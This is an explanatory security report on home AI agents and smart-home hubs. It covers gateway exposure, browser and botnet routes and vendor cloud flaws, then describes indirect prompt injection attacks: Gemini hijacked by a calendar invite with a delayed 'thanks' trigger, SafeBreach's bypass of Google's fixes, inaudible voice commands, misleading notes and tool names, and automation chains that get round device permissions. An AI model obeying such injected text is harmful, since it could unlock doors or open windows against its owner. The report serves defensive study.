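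What an intruder gains depends on what the owner has connected. *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* (2026), from the security company Hunt.io, reports that the control interface stores keys for several AI services, which an intruder could use at the owner's expense. In a connected home, the interface may also hold the token for Home Assistant.

Zhan and colleagues note that OpenClaw's own security guidance treats gateway exposure as one of the main risks, alongside prompt injection. The guidance also assumes that each gateway serves one person, or people who trust each other fully, so OpenClaw does not try to protect a gateway's users from one another. Anyone who can message an agent can therefore steer it towards any tool it has. People who don't trust each other need separate gateways with separate credentials.

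That is a sensible design for a personal assistant, but a household is not always one trusted operator. A lodger or teenager who can message the agent that controls the front door can ask it to open the door, and so can anyone who steals the gateway's token.

### A misconfigured proxy or tunnel

Many owners put a reverse proxy in front of the gateway instead of connecting it directly to the internet. The proxy is a program that accepts outside connections, handles the encryption and passes the requests on. This is generally good practice, but it can accidentally turn off the login.

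Early versions of OpenClaw trusted connections from the same computer, on the reasonable assumption that only the owner used it. But a reverse proxy often runs on that computer too. When the proxy forwarded a stranger's request, it reached the gateway as a local connection, so the gateway gave the stranger the same access as the owner.

A proxy can add the visitor's real address to each request, but anyone can send a request with a false address added. The gateway must therefore accept this information only from proxies the owner has listed. Home Assistant rejects forwarded requests until the owner has named the proxy as trusted. New users find this irritating because their hub seems broken until they find the setting, but it is better than letting strangers use the hub.

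Tunnels also make a home reachable from the internet without open ports on its router. A small program in the house connects to a tunnel company's server and keeps the connection open. The company gives the home a public web address and sends visitors through that connection. Anyone who knows or guesses the web address can reach the login page, even though the router has no forwarding rule and a scan of the home's own IP address finds nothing.

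Unlike a public tunnel, the SSH tunnel in OpenClaw's documentation admits only people who can already log in to the machine. The private network in Zhan and colleagues' test home was similarly restricted. Some products offer both private and public access, and changing one setting is enough to switch from private to public. Owners are increasingly tempted to make that change because they want to connect cloud assistants such as Claude to their hubs.

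### A web page in the owner's browser

A web page may be able to reach a gateway that no scanner can find. The browser runs on the owner's computer, inside the home network, and code in a page can request connections to other addresses, including local ones. Traffic through the router looks normal because the page arrives as the reply to an ordinary request, and the browser's connection to the gateway may never leave the computer.

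Browsers normally prevent a page from one site from reading another site's responses. But this rule doesn't cover WebSockets, the persistent two-way connections that OpenClaw's gateway uses. For these, the browser only attaches the name of the site the page came from, and the receiving program must check it.

CVE-2026-25253 was a flaw in OpenClaw's control panel, which is a web page. The panel accepted a gateway's address from the link that opened it, connected to that address without confirmation and sent the owner's saved token. An attacker could therefore create a link containing their own server's address and receive the token when the owner clicked it. The attacker's page could then use the token to connect to the real gateway through the owner's browser, change its settings and run commands. Setting the gateway to accept only local connections did not prevent this, because the browser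 was local. The project fixed the flaw at the end of January 2026.

In February, the security firm Oasis Security described another flaw, which it called ClawJacked. A web page could connect to the gateway on the visitor's computer and guess the password. The gateway limited guesses, but not for connections from the same machine, so the page could try hundreds per second. It could then register as a trusted device, because the gateway approved local devices automatically. Both the unlimited guessing and the automatic approval relied on the same assumption as in the proxy case, that any connection from the computer comes from its owner. OpenClaw fixed this flaw too.

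The exposure counts are nearly irrelevant to both flaws. If its owner opened a malicious web page, a gateway running an old version behind a router was as vulnerable as one on the public internet. Nobody has counted the gateways behind routers, and internet scans can't detect them.

Older smart-home devices had the same weakness. Many accepted commands from anyone on the home network, and a technique called DNS rebinding let a web page reach them. The page loads from the attacker's server, and the attacker then changes the DNS record, which translates the site's name into an address, to point to a device in the home. The browser still treats both addresses as the same site, so it lets the page read the device's responses.

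Browser makers have started to close this route. Since October 2025, Chrome has asked users for permission before a public website contacts the local network, although the first version of this check did not cover WebSockets. Some users will click "allow" just to dismiss the prompt.

### Another infected device on the same network

Mirai's random probes could not reach a camera behind a router unless the router had a forwarding rule for it. The Kimwolf botnet, which grew from August 2025, got past routers by using residential proxies. These services rent out other people's home internet connections, so a customer's traffic appears to come from a household. The proxy software comes bundled with free apps and games or preinstalled on cheap TV boxes. It opens a connection to the proxy company and waits for requests to relay.

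Such a request normally goes to a public website, but the Kimwolf operators made the proxies send it into the home instead. Some services blocked requests for private addresses. Krebs on Security's *The Kimwolf Botnet is Stalking Your Local Network* reports that the operators got around this by using domain names whose records pointed to private addresses. The names passed the filter, and the request reached the proxy device itself or another device in the house.

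They usually found a TV box there with the Android Debug Bridge, a developers' maintenance tool that can install software, switched on and with no password required. The security company Synthient, which tracked the Kimwolf botnet, examined the Android devices in the pool of IPIDEA, a large Chinese proxy service. Synthient's *A Broken System Fueling Botnets* reports that 67% of them would accept commands from anyone, and that Kimwolf infected such a device within minutes of its joining the pool. Synthient also bought several of the most commonly affected models and found proxy software already running on them, so buying one of these boxes was enough to expose its owner.

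Synthient estimates that the botnet has more than 2 million devices, with large numbers in Vietnam, Brazil, India and Saudi Arabia. It saw about 12 million addresses per week, or about six per device, so counting addresses would again have greatly overstated the botnet's size. The company also cites a peak attack of 29.7 terabits per second, about fifty times as large as Mirai's attack on Krebs on Security.

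Synthient warned eleven proxy providers on 17 December 2025. Eleven days later, IPIDEA blocked the route into home networks. It was apparently the main target because it allowed access to every port. On 19 March 2026, the US Justice Department and its partners announced that they had seized servers controlling Kimwolf and three other botnets, according to Unit 42, the research group of security company Palo Alto Networks. Canadian police later arrested an Ottawa man whom US prosecutors accuse of running Kimwolf.

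Boxes were also being infected independently of Kimwolf. BadBox 2.0 is an older botnet of cheap Android devices, many of which already carry malware when they are sold. Google put it at more than ten million devices when it sued the operators in July 2025. In January 2026, Kimwolf's operators shared a screenshot that suggested they had broken into BadBox 2.0's control panel. Krebs on Security (2026) considers this important. With direct control of those boxes, Kimwolf's operators would no longer need a proxy company's mistake to get into a home. In June, the same site reported on Popa, a botnet that had used millions of TV boxes as relays for four years. It also reported that researchers from several security firms had linked Popa to NetNut, a proxy provider owned by a publicly traded company.

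None of these reports describes criminals searching for AI agents or smart-home hubs. Kimwolf's operators wanted bandwidth, which they rented out or used for attacks. But an attacker with the same access to a TV box can also try the hub's login page, the MQTT broker and a home model server that requires no access key. A gateway that accepts connections only from its own computer is safe from the TV box, but not from proxy software running on that computer, perhaps as part of a free app. Requests relayed by that software would come from the same machine, and early versions of OpenClaw trusted such connections.

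Somebody bought the TV box, plugged it in and gave it the Wi-Fi password, but other people control what it does. It is therefore wrong to assume that the household controls every device on its network.

### The vendor's cloud

In February 2026, a software engineer in Barcelona, Sammy Azdoufal, wanted to steer his new DJI Romo robot vacuum with a PlayStation controller. He used Claude Code, an AI programming agent, to work out how DJI's app communicated with the company's servers, then wrote a program that signed in with his vacuum's token. About 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries responded to it, according to DroneXL (2026). He could view live video, listen through microphones and see floor plans of strangers' homes.

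The vacuums exchanged messages with DJI through an MQTT broker, which checked that each client had a valid token, but not which topics that client was allowed to access. MQTT lets a client subscribe to many topics at once with a wildcard, so one customer could receive the messages of all the others. Azdoufal's program collected more than 100,000 messages in nine minutes.

DJI had encrypted the traffic throughout, as it pointed out, but this made no difference because encryption protects messages on their way to the broker, and the broker itself sent them to the wrong person. Zhan and colleagues mention the case as an example of what compromised credentials can do, which isn't quite right because nobody stole the token. It was Azdoufal's own, and the fault lay in what DJI's server let him do with it.

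DJI says in *Security and Continuous Improvement* that it found the problem itself in late January, before two researchers reported it, and that it saw no evidence of misuse. It released fixes on 8 and 10 February. DroneXL, drawing on reporting by The Verge, adds that DJI had declared the problem solved shortly before Azdoufal demonstrated that thousands of vacuums were still visible, because the first fix had not reached all of DJI's servers. DJI also notes that the Romo is certified to ETSI EN 303 645, the European standard for consumer IoT security, but doesn't say whether the testers examined the access rules on its servers.

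Shark's robot vacuums had a more dangerous form of the same fault. Each vacuum identified itself to Amazon's cloud with a digital certificate, but a researcher known as tokay0 found that SharkNinja, the maker, had not limited each certificate to its own device. According to Tom's Hardware's *Robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands*, an attacker with one vacuum's certificate could send commands to others in the same Amazon region, which ran them with full administrator rights. On some models, this gave access to the camera, the map of the home and the Wi-Fi password.

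The researcher watched one region for 24 hours and saw 1,517,605 serial numbers, 673,816 of them from devices that replied in a way that indicated support for remote commands. Here too, a reachable device was not necessarily exploitable. He took over only vacuums he had bought himself, and Malwarebytes' *Shark vacuum flaw exposes cameras, home maps and Wi-Fi passwords* (2026) quotes him as saying that it is difficult to estimate how many devices were affected. The replies are still strong evidence that the number was large, because the weakness was in a cloud policy rather than in the settings of individual homes.

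tokay0 reported the flaw on 1 March and published it in July, after SharkNinja had missed its own deadline for a fix. The company closed the hole on 20 July, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026), which also found no public evidence of criminal use. Owners did not have to install anything. That is the advantage of a fault in the cloud: one change protects everybody, though for twenty weeks no owner could have made that change.

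A third maker, Unitree, had a similar flaw. Until the company fixed it in July 2026, its cloud service gave the secret key of a G1 humanoid robot to any logged-in customer without checking who owned the robot. All three companies knew who was connecting but didn't check whether that person was allowed to control the particular device.

Running the agent at home does not close this route. As long as a vacuum or lock stays connected to the maker's servers, commands sent through them can bypass the agent, the hub and any rules the owner has set there. The Shark flaw could also open another route, because an attacker who could run programs on the vacuum had a computer inside the home network, as with an infected TV box.

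### "Behind the router" was never a security boundary

IoT researchers have known for years that network address translation was never meant to keep attackers out, and the same is true for agents. US prosecutors described Kimwolf's targets as devices traditionally "firewalled" from the internet, Krebs on Security reports, but Kimwolf still compromised two million of them.

The lesson of the default passwords applies less directly to OpenClaw, which never had a list of 62 factory logins for an attacker to try. Its equivalent was a set of exceptions for local connections: it required no login behind a proxy, set no limit on login guesses, and approved new devices automatically. Each exception saved the owner a little trouble but was safe only if nobody else could start a connection from the computer running OpenClaw. The attacks on smart-home devices through web browsers had given developers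 good reason to doubt that this condition would hold.

An agent's main effect is to make a single login more valuable to an intruder. Mirai had to break into devices one by one, and each camera it took over could do little more than send traffic. A gateway may hold the credentials for every device in the home and for the owner's email, and an intruder can ask it in plain language what it can do. Separating networks, so that the TV box can't reach the agent's computer, removes some routes of attack. But the gateway, the broker and the model server should each require a login even from machines on the home network, since any of those machines may be compromised.

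## Can a message or a voice make the agent act against its owner?

A message or a voice can make the agent act against its owner if the agent reads or hears it and has permission to use the device. A login on the gateway stops strangers from giving the agent orders directly, but it doesn't block instructions in text that the agent reads while working for its owner. Because the agent is already logged in, it can open or switch on anything the owner has let it control if it follows those instructions.

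This form of prompt injection is called indirect because the instruction arrives in content that the agent looks up. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes it as a mismatch of authority. The content should only supply information, but its writer can steer the agent without the right to do so.

The general problem is older than language models. In 1988 the programmer Norm Hardy described a "confused deputy", a program that an outsider tricks into misusing rights it holds for somebody else.

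### A calendar invitation that turned on the boiler

Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, tested three assistants based on Google's Gemini models: the web app, the mobile app and Google Assistant. They assumed that the attacker knows the victim's email address and can send an email, send an invitation or share a document. The attacker needs no special equipment or expertise in machine learning. The researchers ran all the experiments on their own accounts.

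The attack on home devices went through the mobile app:

1. The attacker sends a calendar invitation with instructions in its title.
2. The owner asks Gemini about upcoming events. Gemini's calendar agent fetches them, and the title comes back with the rest.
3. Gemini answers the question, and no device does anything yet.
4. The owner says "thanks", and Gemini tells the Google Home agent to operate the device.

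Wired's *Hackers Hijacked Google’s Gemini AI With a Poisoned Calendar Invite* (2025) describes an attack in a Tel Aviv flat that turned off the lights, rolled up the shutters on four windows and turned on the boiler.

Waiting for "thanks" got around a safeguard in Gemini, where a main model plans the work and passes tasks to specialised agents for the calendar, email or home. Google let only the main model start another agent and kept each agent's working context private, so the calendar agent couldn't operate the boiler. But it had to report the events to the main model, and one of the event titles contained the attacker's instructions.

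Google also prevented injected text from immediately starting an unrelated agent. The attack got around this by making the instructions wait for the owner's next message, so the device command seemed to follow from something the owner had just said. People thank an assistant out of habit, so the attacker could expect a trigger word such as "thanks" to come soon. According to Wired, the independent researcher Johann Rehberger had demonstrated this technique against Gemini in February 2024, a year before Nassi and colleagues reported their attacks to Google.

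*The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) notes that instructions in a calendar event take effect again only when a question about the calendar brings the event back up, and even then not reliably. Instructions that an agent saves to its memory can last longer.

### How the researchers rated the risks

Nassi and colleagues list 14 attack scenarios, most of which do not involve home devices. They scored the impact of each by its worst effect on the victim's money, daily life, safety or privacy. They calculated likelihood by averaging six scores, including those for the equipment, skill and preparation time an attacker would need. They then estimated how much a set of defences would lower the risk.

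| Scenario | Risk without the defences | Estimated risk with them |
|---|---|---|
| Opening windows, streaming video of the user, stealing emails, a worm that spreads by email | Critical | Medium |
| Stealing meeting details, phishing | Very high | Medium |
| Turning on the boiler, switching lights, locating the user, abusive speech | High | Low |
| Spam, deleting or adding calendar events, downloading a file | Medium | Very low |
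| Disinformation through the assistant's memory | Low | Very low |

The researchers gave opening the windows the top rating mainly for privacy, because someone could then photograph the resident. They rated the danger of burglary one level lower. The difference matters somewhat in the Tel Aviv flat, where raised shutters let people look in but not climb in.

The paper rates 73% of the threats as high-risk or worse, although its own list gives ten out of 14, or 71%. It also describes all 14 as demonstrated, but it supports the phishing and worm attacks only by arguing that they extend other attacks, and the disinformation case relies on an earlier demonstration by Rehberger. These problems don't affect the home-device results, because the researchers did switch the devices. However, they give no success rates, so the study shows that the attack was possible but not how often it would have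 worked.

The researchers estimated the last column of the table rather than measuring it. They assumed that an attacker facing the defences would need AI expertise, a cluster of graphics processors, detailed knowledge of the safeguards and months of preparation. This gives a likelihood score of 1.17, just under the limit of 1.2 for "unlikely". One more point on any of the six scores would have raised the estimate for the windows from medium to high.

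### Google's fixes, and the attack that got past them

Nassi and colleagues told Google about the attacks on 22 February 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to respond. Google then required user confirmation for more kinds of risky action in Gemini, including device control. It also added classifiers, models that check content for malicious instructions, and tightened Gemini's handling of links. Google says it then reran the original attacks, with many variations, to check the defences.

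Google's statement calls the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers used them to turn on a real boiler. Andy Wen, a security manager at Google, told Wired that malicious hackers had not used the flaws and that real prompt injection attacks were "exceedingly rare". He also said that the researchers had changed the default settings for who can add invitations to a calendar.

The researchers replied that some of their attacks had worked through email subjects and document titles. That answer is good for the study as a whole but weaker for the home, because the demonstrations with windows, lights and the boiler all used invitations. But stricter calendar settings would only help against strangers. A former partner or a colleague may already be a known sender, and has more reason than a stranger to interfere with a particular home.

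A researcher at SafeBreach, the security company where Yair works, soon got around the fixes. Gemini refused every time he tried the old delayed technique, but it would still open a window if the owner appeared to have just agreed to it. SafeBreach's *Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026) reports that he found a way to get a "yes" from an owner who believed they were answering a harmless question, which let him control windows, lights and a boiler again. The attack started from a phone notification, such as a WhatsApp or text message, so calendar settings didn't block it.

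SafeBreach reported this to Google on 17 August 2025, the same month the first study became public. On 14 November, Google confirmed that an improved classifier now stopped the attack. According to TechRepublic's *Malicious WhatsApp, Slack Alerts Could Have Exposed Millions of Android Users*, the researchers found no evidence that anyone had used the attack in the real world.

Google's defences differed slightly from the set that Nassi and colleagues had rated. The researchers had expected an attacker to need a computing cluster and inside knowledge, but one person got past Google's version by trial and error. Confirmation failed in this case because the owner didn't know what they were confirming.

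Google doesn't claim to have solved indirect prompt injection, which Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, describes as "not the kind of technical problem you 'solve' and move on". Google first blocks a newly discovered attack with fixed rules, because it can update them quickly. It then generates variations of the attack and uses them to retrain its classifiers and make Gemini itself more resistant. This should make an attack harder to repeat, but only after someone has discovered it.

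### Are these attacks still rare?

Prompt injections are rare on the public web. For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed about 15,300 injections on 11,700 pages, or roughly one affected page per 100,000 addresses. Many of the injections aimed to improve somebody's reputation, protect content from AI systems or detect bots. Their targets included search systems, customer-support agents and hiring software. In tests on 13 models, smaller models followed the instructions up to 8% of the time.

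Google published the results of a similar search in April 2026, using a public archive that adds two to three billion pages a month. It found pranks, attempts to promote businesses and requests that AI systems stay away. A few pages contained crude attempts to steal data or delete files, and some looked like experiments by the site's owner. The number of malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google doesn't give the starting number.

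Neither search covers private email, calendars or phone notifications, the channels used in the attacks on Gemini. An invitation sent to one household leaves no trace on the public web. Criminals also appear to have become interested in these channels. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Barracuda found phishing emails written to manipulate both the human reader and an AI assistant. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) describes criminals developing injection tools to use against AI agents.

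Wen called such attacks "exceedingly rare" in August 2025. That is probably no longer true for email, but it may still be true for home devices, since the known cases are demonstrations by researchers. However, victims might not recognise an attack, because the hub's log would show a normal command from the owner's assistant.

### Commands that people can't hear

Voice assistants had a form of this weakness long before they used language models. A basic smart speaker acts on whatever its microphone picks up, regardless of the source. In 2017 Burger King ran a television advert designed to wake Google's speakers in viewers' homes, and Google blocked that recording within hours. Researchers soon found ways to give commands that nobody in the room would notice.

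*DolphinAttack* (2017), from Zhejiang University, describes how to send voice commands as ultrasound, which is too high-pitched for people to hear. A microphone's electronics distort the signal slightly, which creates a copy of the command at frequencies the assistant recognises as speech. The attack worked on Siri, Alexa and Google's assistant, among others, but only from within about 1.75 metres.

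*Light Commands* (Sugawara, Cyr and colleagues, 2020) showed that an attacker can use a laser to send commands to voice-controlled devices. Small microphones respond to light of changing brightness much as they do to sound, so a modulated beam can carry a spoken command. The attack worked from up to 110 metres away, and also through a window from another building. The researchers could open garage doors and smart locks because many devices did not verify who was speaking. Where a speaker could recognise its owner's voice, the feature was often off by default and usually checked the voice only on the wake word.

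In *Alexa versus Alexa* (2022), Esposito, Sgandurra and Bella made Echo Dot speakers give commands to themselves. If an attacker can get the speaker to play a recording, for example over Bluetooth, its microphone picks up the commands and Alexa carries them out. Amazon later fixed a part of the attack that used Alexa skills, which are add-ons from other companies.

Each of these three attacks needed special equipment, a clear line of sight or earlier access to the speaker. Vendors mostly limited what a false command could do instead of changing the microphones. They asked for a spoken PIN before unlocking a door and offered to recognise the voices of household members. A PIN is a sensible defence against all three attacks because it doesn't depend on how the false command reached the speaker.

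### Do language models make the problem worse?

An attacker with a laser had to see the speaker, but the sender of a malicious invitation can be in another country and can send the same text to thousands of people for almost nothing. SafeBreach points out that conversation increases the risk. When Gemini asks a question aloud, it opens the microphone for the reply, which gives an attacker more chances to get something useful out of the owner.

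Some newer models also process sound directly, without turning it into text. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (2026) shows that small changes to ordinary speech or music can carry instructions to such models without a listener noticing. The changes don't need to match what the user has asked for. An assistant that transcribes speech first may be less exposed, because the hidden instructions would have to appear in the transcript.

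A language model could in principle tell that a voice on television isn't talking to it. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PromptShield Home*, tested this with 17 video clips they acted out in a home. In 14 clips, the correct response was to do nothing or ask, for example when someone on television said something that sounded like a command. The other three clips, which showed two real commands and one real fall, called for action.

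The researchers judged from the clips that a conventional detector would have acted in all 17, because each contained something that would trigger it, but they did not run one. The language models instead failed to act when they should have. When Qwen3-VL-30B saw only the pictures, it acted wrongly in none of the 14 clips that required no action, and when it also got a description of the scene, it acted wrongly in one. But it carried out neither of the real commands and missed the fall, as did every other single model in the test. A combination of two models took one of the three necessary actions but also missed the fall.

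Adding a transcript of the sound made Qwen3-VL-30B less safe, and it took wrong actions in four of 14 clips. The researchers blame errors in the transcripts. Plain transcripts, which many home assistants pass to their models, also don't show whether the words came from a person or a television. A smaller model that processed the sound directly usually asked the user what to do, but its apparent caution was unreliable, because it changed its decision on repeated runs in 16 of the 17 clips.

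With so few clips, a single decision changes the error rate by seven percentage points. A program that refused everything would have been right 82% of the time, because most clips called for no action. Products on sale carry out their owners' commands, so their makers must have set them to refuse less often, and this test doesn't measure how many false commands they accept as a result. It does suggest that these models are better at ignoring the television than at recognizing when someone is speaking to them.

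### Device names, sensor readings and camera images

An agent also reads text from the home itself. The hub gives it device names, readings and sometimes logs, and a camera may show it written words. An outsider can influence all of these. A rogue device may have a name its maker chose, and a log may record a username that a stranger typed into a login page.

There seems to be no published test of attacks through device names in a home. The nearest equivalent is *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026), which studied web pages that offer tools to AI agents. The agent used a malicious tool with a plausible name and no deceptive description in 39% of cases on average. A name by itself worked only when it collided with a genuine tool's name.

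A rogue plug named "hall heater" might exploit the same effect. The name wouldn't need to contain an instruction, because the agent would send the plug commands meant for the real heater. The owner might notice only that the hall was cold.

Misleading text in a camera's view can also make an agent act against its owner. *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) placed misleading notes in a robot's workspace and ran 5,670 trials with three models. When an attack succeeded, the model had almost always mentioned the note in its reasoning. Attacks succeeded about as often against GPT-4o as against Gemini 2.5 Flash, but for different reasons. GPT-4o followed 77% of the notes it mentioned and Gemini followed 56%, but the figures imply that Gemini mentioned the note in about half of its trials and GPT-4o in about a third. A model that gets better at noticing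 text could therefore become easier to attack, unless it also gets better at ignoring what it reads.

| What misled the model | Model | Attacks or clips with a wrong action |
|---|---|---|
| Notes in a robot's view (*Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*) | GPT-4o | 27.0% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29.4% |
| | Qwen3-VL-32B | 5.0% |
| A plausible tool name on a web page (*WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning*) | GPT-5.4 | 55% |
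| | Claude Opus | 50% |
| | Gemini 2.5 | 12% |
| Speech, screen text and gestures in a home (Zhang and colleagues) | Qwen3-VL-30B, pictures only | 0 or 1 of 14 |
| | Qwen3-VL-30B with transcript | 4 of 14 |
| | Omni-7B, sound and pictures | 0 or 1 of 14 |

Only the last group comes from a home, and it includes ordinary household talk as well as misleading content. Newer models have replaced several of those in the table. The rates also vary too much by task to give a single figure for the risk of injection. In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, attempts succeeded at most 8.5% of the time on any model. The tool-name attack succeeded much more often, perhaps because it didn't ask the model to do anything suspicious.

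Distance limits attacks through a camera. *Devil in the Lens* (2026) tested printed instructions on models that see through wearable cameras, and distance affected the attacks' success more than any other physical factor tested. A card held up to a video doorbell is therefore a more likely threat than a poster across the street.

Attackers also achieve simple goals more easily than complicated ones. In *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026), a model that read the attacker's text as part of its surroundings struggled to complete a sequence of four actions. That difficulty offers little protection in a smart home, where opening the garage takes a single command. In 12.5% of all runs, the robot finished both its owner's task and the attacker's, so an owner who checked only whether the task was done would have missed the attack.

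### What ordinary input validation can and cannot do

Input validation, which means checking data before a program uses it, works well for conventional software. Home Assistant has had two flaws that let a malicious device name run code in the browser of someone viewing the dashboard. One was in a graph's pop-up label, and Home Assistant lists it as fixed in version 2025.10.2. The other was in the map display and required the victim to hover over a particular point, according to Mondoo's *CVE-2026-33044*. Version 2026.01 fixed it.

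Developers usually fix such flaws by converting a few special characters so that the browser displays the name instead of running it. This is reliable because browsers follow exact rules about what counts as code. Language models have no such rules, and an instruction in plain English needs none of those characters, so a name that is now harmless to the browser can still mislead the agent.

Validation can still give an attacker fewer opportunities. A hub can limit the length of device names and ask the owner to approve them. A program that reads web pages for the agent can remove text that human visitors can't see. About 70% of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found were in parts of the page that browsers don't display. But the program should keep the structure of the remaining page instead of converting it to plain text, because the models were less likely to obey an injection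 when they could see that structure.

Filters for suspicious wording have mixed results. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) hid instructions in computer logs and asked GPT-4o mini to classify the entries as malicious or harmless. Direct orders to ignore previous instructions never worked, even without a filter, and neither did encoded ones. False claims of authority worked best. A filter that weakened these claims before the model read them helped more than restricting the model to two possible answers, because that restriction applies only after the model has read the claim. So limiting a home agent to "lock" and "unlock" doesn't stop a false claim from influencing which one it chooses.

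The simplest defence is to keep the text from the model altogether. In the trials with robots, three simple measures reduced successful attacks by 75% to 100%. One masked any writing in the camera image, but a robot with that protection may be unable to read the label on a medicine bottle.

False sensor readings are harder to catch because they don't have to contain any text. *RIPA* (2026) describes a robot whose software condenses 360 distance measurements into a short description of its surroundings for the model. An attacker who falsifies the measurements can make the model steer the robot into danger, even though the software works correctly and every number is plausible. In a home, somebody could cool a temperature sensor so that the agent turns up the heating. A conventional thermostat would make the same mistake. In both cases, it helps to compare the reading with a second sensor,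 provided the attacker can't tamper with that one too.

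## Which devices and functions should the agent be allowed to use?

An agent should have only the functions that its regular tasks need, because attackers sometimes get past a model's defences, and the agent's permissions then determine how much damage they can do. The owner should choose these functions based on how much harm each could do if someone misled the agent. Permission for a whole device is often too broad. For a door lock, it would let the agent unlock the door as well as lock it. Barring the agent from a device isn't always enough, because the home's automation rules may let it affect that device indirectly.

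### Apps that could do more than they needed

Overprivilege means holding more permissions than a task needs, and researchers knew of it in smart-home apps long before AI agents arrived. *Security Analysis of Emerging Smart Home Applications* (Fernandes, Jung and Prakash, 2016) examined 499 apps for SmartThings, Samsung's hub platform. Outside developers wrote many of these apps, which ran on SmartThings' servers and sent commands to devices in the home. The researchers compared the permissions each app received with those its code used, and found two causes of overprivilege.

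The first problem was that SmartThings bundled commands and readings into "capabilities". One capability covered both locking and unlocking, so an app that only locked the door at night could also unlock it. Because of this bundling, 276 apps (55%) could use commands or readings they didn't need.

The second was that an app received every capability of any device the owner selected for it. An app that asked only to read a lock's battery level could also open the lock and change its codes. At least 213 apps (43%) gained capabilities they didn't need in this way, and their developers could not prevent it.

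These figures count unused permissions, and most of the apps were probably harmless. But 68 apps used capabilities they had never requested, for example to change the colour of a light as well as its brightness. Removing the excess permissions would have broken those features, so the flaw became harder to fix as more apps relied on it.

Fernandes and colleagues built four attacks to show what could go wrong:

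- They added a new code to a door lock through an existing app that was only meant to lock and unlock it. This required the owner to click a link and log in, which gave the researchers the app's access token.
- An app disguised as a battery monitor read new lock codes as the owner set them and sent them out by text message.
- An app with no device permissions falsely reported a change in the home's status. Another app then stopped switching the lights on and off to make an empty house look occupied.
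- An app with no device permissions faked a reading from a carbon monoxide detector, and another app sounded the siren.

The last three attacks work only if the owner installs a malicious app. The researchers surveyed 22 SmartThings users to see whether people would install one. Seventeen were interested in a battery monitor, and 20 would have let it monitor their door lock. Only three realised that it could send out the door codes, even though 12 of the 22 had more than six years of professional programming experience.

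The researchers told SmartThings about the flaws in December 2015. By April 2016, the company had staff checking apps for the programming weakness behind the first attack and said it intended to limit apps to the access they needed. It did not announce a redesign of the capabilities. Two years later, owners could stop outside apps from using certain capabilities, according to *Rethinking Access Control and Authentication for the Home Internet of Things (IoT)* (He, Golla and colleagues, 2018).

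Overprivilege is harder to measure in an agent than in an app. An app's code shows which commands it can use, but an agent's task depends on what the owner asks for next. The hub's history is probably the best substitute for that code. If the agent hasn't operated the garage door in three months, the owner can remove its access to the door and restore it when needed.

### Similar commands, different risks

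Fernandes and colleagues recommend grouping commands by risk. Turning an oven on at the wrong time can start a fire, while turning it off usually only ruins a meal. According to documentation quoted in the forum thread *Nabu Casa Alexa secure entities*, Home Assistant's connection to Google Assistant requires a spoken PIN to unlock a door or open a garage door, but not to lock or close one.

The safer command depends on the device. Turning off an oven is safe, but turning off the heating during a frost can burst the pipes. The risk also depends on the home. In The Conversation's *Security risks in the age of smart homes*, Fernandes wrote that he wouldn't mind connecting his window shades or desk lamps, but would be wary of connecting door locks, fire alarms and ovens. That seems sensible, though raising the shades can let people look in, as in the Tel Aviv flat.

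### How an agent can open a window it isn't allowed to control

In the false-alarm attack, an app that had no permission to use the siren got another app to sound it. An agent can similarly use a home's automation rules to operate devices it has no permission to use.

Many such rules run on IFTTT ("If This Then That"), a service that connects devices and online accounts. *Some Recipes Can Do More Than Spoil Your Appetite* (Surbatovich, Aljuraidan and colleagues, 2017) analysed 19,323 rules that users had published. The researchers labelled each trigger and action by who could cause it and who could see it. They counted a rule as potentially unsafe if it let less trusted people control something or revealed private information to more people. By this definition, 49.9% of the rules were potentially unsafe, and 37.0% were unsafe even when the researchers treated doubtful cases as safe.

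One published rule opened a window when the house got too hot. Surbatovich and colleagues point out that a burglar could cut the power to the air conditioning at an outdoor fuse box and wait for the window to open.

The researchers also looked for chains, in which one rule triggers another, either directly or through heat, light or sound. They didn't know which rules each person used, so they drew random sets of 30 rules, favouring popular ones. These sets contained 1.2 chains on average, and about half of the chains included a rule that was definitely unsafe.

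An agent can also start a chain of events that operates a device it isn't allowed to control. Suppose the owner has barred the agent from the window opener but lets it control the hall heater. If a rule on the hub opens the window when the hall reaches 26 degrees, the agent can open the window by turning up the heater.

1. A stranger's message misleads the agent into setting the heater to 30 degrees.
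2. The hub accepts the command, because the agent may use the heater and 30 is a valid setting.
3. The hall warms up, and after a while the sensor reports 26 degrees.
4. The hub opens the window, as the owner's rule requires.

The agent never used a device that was off limits, and the log would show the owner's rule as the reason the window opened. The owner could prevent this attack by capping the temperature the agent can set at 23 degrees. The sun might still heat the hall to 26, but an attacker could no longer choose when the window opens. The rule could also require somebody to be at home.

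On some hubs, the agent may be able to trigger the window rule without heating the room. The tools that openHAB offers to AI assistants include one that can change a device's recorded state without sending the device a command, and another that can run or disable existing rules. Neither needs any of the optional permissions, so a misled agent might record 30 degrees in a cold hall or run the window rule directly. Fernandes and colleagues' fake carbon monoxide reading worked much like the first tool, except that openHAB requires a valid login.

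Heat is only one way that devices can affect each other. A robot vacuum can set off a motion sensor. An agent allowed to use only a speaker could talk to another voice assistant, which might have permission to unlock the door.

### Are risky rules common?

Few of the rules people use seem dangerous on their own. In *How Risky Are Real Users' IFTTT Applets?*, Cobb, Surbatovich and colleagues (2020) collected 732 rules from 28 people and found potential violations in about 57%, slightly more than in the 2017 study. But when they considered what each rule was for, they found that just over 3% of all rules could cause harm by revealing information, and 8.6% posed a serious risk of letting the wrong person control something.

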